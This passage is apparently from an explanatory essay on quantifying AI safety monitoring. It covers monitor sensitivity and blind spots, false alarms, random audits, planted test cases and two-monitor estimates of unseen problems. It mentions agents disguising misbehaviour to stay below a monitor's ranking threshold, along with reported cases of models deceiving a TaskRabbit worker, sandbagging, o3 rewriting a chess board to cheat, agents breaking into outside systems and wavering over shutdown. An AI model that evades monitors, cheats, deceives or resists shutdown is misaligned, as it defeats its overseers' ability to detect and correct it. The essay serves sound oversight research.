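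A monitor watches many actions, so the evidence from its silence accumulates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent misbehaves once per 1,000 actions on average, and a 90% chance that it never does. It takes 5,000 actions, people check every flag, and none of the flags is right. If *q* is the chance of this result when the agent does misbehave, the probability that it misbehaves is now

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

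A misbehaving agent would have taken about five bad actions. If the monitor has sensitivity *s* and its misses are independent, *q* is about e^(−5*s*).

| Monitor | *q* after 5,000 actions | Probability after 5,000 actions | Probability after 50,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% sensitivity, independent misses | 37% | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 80% sensitivity, independent misses | 1.8% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
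| 20% chance of being blind to this kind of misbehaviour, otherwise catches everything | 20.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

If misses are independent, a developer can make up for low sensitivity by watching for longer, but this doesn't work if the monitor has a blind spot. On average, the last two monitors would each catch 80% of the bad actions, but the one that may have a blind spot leaves a probability of about 2% however long it watches. A developer that publishes only a monitor's average sensitivity therefore omits essential information about whether the monitor's misses are independent.

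Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the threshold formula to the decision to release a model. If releasing an unsafe model does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the developer should wait until the odds of danger are below 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. In the example, the odds fall below that threshold after about 3,000 actions without a true flag from the monitor with 80% sensitivity, or about 12,000 from the one with 20% sensitivity, but they never do with the monitor that has the possible blind spot.

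A safety case usually has several parts, and the doubts about them add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a cyberattack safety case. The fragment had just seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. That allows about 0.7% doubt per part, so a 2.2% doubt about one part is three times too much. They add that the requirement could be less strict if several different arguments supported the same claim.

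These calculations assume that people check every flag and recognise the real problems. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, makes a similar assumption. Because health workers follow up every positive result, the study can treat false positives as impossible and use the sensitivity of a region's surveillance to calculate the chance that the region is free of infection. Under this assumption, false alarms create work but don't make an absence of flags any less informative.

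False alarms matter much more if nobody checks the flags. Suppose the monitor with 80% sensitivity also flags 0.5% of harmless actions. It would raise about 25 false alarms in 5,000 actions, and a misbehaving agent would add about 4 correct flags. If the developer saw 25 unchecked flags, the probability that the agent misbehaves would fall from 10% to only about 8%. If people had checked all the flags and found nothing, it would fall to 0.2%. If they checked them but recognised only half of the real problems, the effective sensitivity would be 40% and the probability would be about 1.5%. The figures on human review that GovAI recommends would reveal this loss of sensitivity.

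### How common an unseen problem could be

The example assumed that a misbehaving agent misbehaves once per 1,000 actions. A developer can put an upper limit on the rate without such an assumption. If a problem occurs at rate *p*, the chance that *N* independent trials contain none is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so 3/*N* is the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate when no problem is seen. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 5,000 actions contain no problem, the limit is about one in 1,667.

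An overseer with sensitivity *s* sees only that share of the problems, so the limit becomes

3 / (*sN*).

For 5,000 actions, that is 0.075% at 80% sensitivity and 0.3% at 20%. The sensitivity is also uncertain, so a cautious developer would use the lower end of its confidence interval, about 70% for auto mode on real actions.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The basic rule of three uses only the number of patients.

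Kaur applies the rule to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. That is useful evidence about common problems but not rare ones. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass this test 59% of the time, and the developer would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

Even these figures are too favourable if the trials resemble one another. Test writers often produce many prompts from a single template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's illustrations, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective number of prompts falls by a factor of 3.4. The 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is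 only approximate.

Published results often leave out what readers need for such calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that when a developer reports a rate of 0% without the number of trials, the figure may be rounded. Readers also need to know what was counted. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Thirty attempts at one task provide much less evidence about other tasks than one attempt at each of 30 different tasks.

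*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a clean record can be less reassuring than one with a few failures when an assessor doubts that the tests are independent. A clean run may mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests were easy or the checker overlooked failures. Finding a few failures at least shows that the tests and the checker can detect some.

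*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that raised no flags during 12 days of real use, which left its precision undefined. It caused no false alarms, but users also found no failures of the relevant kind, so the 12 days gave no evidence that it could catch one.

A developer may also want to know how likely the next test session is to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. A standard estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit on this chance that developers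 can check after every session.

Repeated checking would invalidate an ordinary limit, because a developer could stop when the figure happens to look low. Li and colleagues' limit stays valid whenever the developer stops. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was also tighter than the limits from simpler methods based on the 1953 estimate. Their method can be extended to imperfect AI judges by having people label some of the sessions, but the estimate will still leave out any kind of failure that both the judge and the people overlook.

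### When false alarms become misses

The main argument that false alarms are worse is that people have limited time to read flags. Suppose a company's staff can read 500 flags a day. One monitor flags 95% of real problems and raises 5,000 flags a day, while another flags 70% and raises 500. If staff read a random tenth of the first monitor's flags, they see only 9.5% of the real problems. With the second monitor, they can read every flag and see 70%.

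If the monitor scores each item for suspicion, however, staff can read the 500 highest-scoring flags instead of choosing 500 at random. Suppose the company produces 100,000 transcripts a day and very few are bad. The two monitors then have false-alarm rates of about 5% and 0.5%, which give *d′* values of about 3.3 and 3.1. They are almost the same monitor set at two thresholds, so the top 500 flags from one should be about as useful as all 500 from the other.

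| Sensitivity | Flags a day | Flags that people read | Real problems that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 500 at random | 9.5% |
| 70% | 500 | All 500 | 70% |
| 95% | 5,000 | The 500 most suspicious | About 76% |

In the two-bell-curve model, ranking recovers most of the loss, so the extra 4,500 flags do little harm. Another model could also read them, as Claude did with the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search.

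Ranking works only if the scores are informative, and it does not help with a monitor that answers only yes or no. An agent trying to avoid detection might also make its misbehaviour look only mildly suspicious, so it never reaches the top 500. The company could guard against this by reading the 450 most suspicious flags and 50 random ones from the rest. In this example, that would reduce the share of problems that reach a person by about one percentage point, and over time the company could use the random flags to estimate how many problems the ranking leaves unread.

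Staff may not recognise a bad transcript even when the monitor sends it to them. If 10 of the 100,000 transcripts were bad, only seven or eight of the 500 flags that staff read would be right, and people tend to overlook problems that are so rare. Any bad transcript they overlook counts against the safety case as a miss, even though the monitor flagged it.

### Mistaken claims of scheming

Some false alarms do harm without causing any misses. For example, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that a model is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that much of the scheming research they reviewed was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way.

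They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many researchers took such examples as evidence of language. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied video of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeated a request for an orange.

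Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In a study of sandbagging, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, so the results couldn't show whether the models were underperforming strategically or just following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model might have just played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's finding that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

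They suggest testing whether a model behaves the same way in a harmless scenario. Suppose a model wavers between finishing its task and obeying an instruction to shut down. Researchers could tell another copy to recommend one dessert, then tell it that a different dessert is better. If the copy wavers just as often, the model's response to the shutdown instruction is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

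Summerfield and colleagues made their criticism in July 2025. AI agents have since broken into real outside systems, so harmful behaviour is no longer confined to artificial scenarios. But the agents' motives can still be unclear, as when Claude Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation. A safety case doesn't always have to establish the motive, because a claim that a model won't break into outside systems is false once it has done so. Motives matter more for predicting what else the model might do. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better methods because they think the risk should be taken seriously.

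Frequent false accusations also make true ones less convincing. Suppose 10% of models scheme and evaluators catch 80% of them. If evaluators wrongly accuse 2% of the other models, an accused model has an 82% chance of being a schemer. If they wrongly accuse 20%, that chance is only 31%, and a regulator might reasonably ignore a correct accusation.

A false accusation can delay a useful product or lead the developer to restrict it for everyone. But the developer will probably challenge the accusation and repeat the test with better controls, whereas a miss is likely to remain in the safety case.

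### How to measure misses

The most direct way to estimate a monitor's sensitivity is to plant known problems and count how many it catches. If it catches 40 of 50, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The estimate applies only to problems like the planted ones. A developer can't plant a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, and real attackers may hide their actions better.

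When a developer suspects a particular blind spot, a planted case can be far more useful than more monitoring. In the earlier example, more monitoring couldn't bring the probability that the agent misbehaves below about 2%. If the monitor caught a planted case that tested the blind spot, the developer could rule that blind spot out, and after the same 5,000 actions without a true flag, the probability would be less than 0.1%.

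The rule of three can also apply to kinds of problem. A monitor that catches planted cases of 30 kinds could still miss up to 10% of kinds. That limit holds only if the 30 are a random sample of the kinds that agents would attempt, but in practice they are the ones the developer thought of.

For red teams, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability, so that the developer can measure how often the red team's method reveals it. The method also needs testing on acceptable models. Suppose it produces harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it then finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it produced harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. A very high false-alarm rate can therefore make a negative result much less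 informative, as well as a positive one. According to Kaur, laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

Random checks of unflagged items can find problems that the developer wouldn't have thought to plant, and can show where further checking is most useful. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), auditors checked 350 records that an AI model had labelled and found 62 misses and 8 false alarms, so the next round of checks went to the unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about location, a check of the same size found 28 misses and 12 false alarms, which was a good reason to check both flagged and unflagged records.

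Not every item needs the same chance of a check, as long as the developer sets and records the chances beforehand. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default whenever there is money for them. The method starts from a model's prediction for each item. For each item that a person checks, it then adds

(human verdict − prediction) / chance of a check,

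where the verdict is 1 for a problem and 0 otherwise. Suppose an item has a predicted 2% chance of being a problem and a 1-in-50 chance of a check. If a person checks it and finds a real problem, it adds 0.98 × 50, or 49, to the estimated number of problems, because it stands for about 50 similar items that nobody read. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, although poor predictions make it vary more.

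An overseer's sensitivity can also vary with how hard an item is for it. Shen and colleagues therefore estimate a judge's error rates separately at different levels of its confidence. This reduced the mean squared error of their estimated failure rates by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

It takes many random checks to find a rare problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether a company's staff understand the research that AI does for them. If 25% of contributions would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 1,000 would fail, the same chance would take about 4,600 audits. Developers can check unflagged items more often if they look somewhat suspicious, but every item still has to have some chance of being checked.

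A method that takes less work is to run two monitors on the same items and compare their finds. Suppose the first finds 40 real problems and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The first monitor caught 24 of the second's 30, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. If so, its 40 finds imply about 50 problems in total. Together the monitors found 46, so both missed about 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

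People first have to confirm that the finds are real. If each monitor also had 10 false alarms that the other didn't share, and the developer counted them as real problems, the estimated total would be 50 × 40 / 24, or about 83.

The method can work well when the gaps in two records have separate causes. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to estimate how many actions were missing from every log of an AI system. The experiment repeatedly shut down and restarted the programs that passed on the records. In the main test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

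Monitors are less likely to fail independently, especially if they come from the same developer or were trained on similar data. Clymer and colleagues suggest training monitors on different data and then testing whether their mistakes still coincide. If they do, the two-monitor estimate of unseen problems is too low. Suppose there are 100 problems, and neither monitor can recognise 50 of them. If the monitors independently catch 80% and 60% of the rest, they will again find 40 and 30, with 24 in common. The estimate will still be 4 unseen problems, when there are actually 54. Finding the 50 that neither monitor can recognise would take planted cases of the same kind, or random checks by someone who doesn't share the blind spot.
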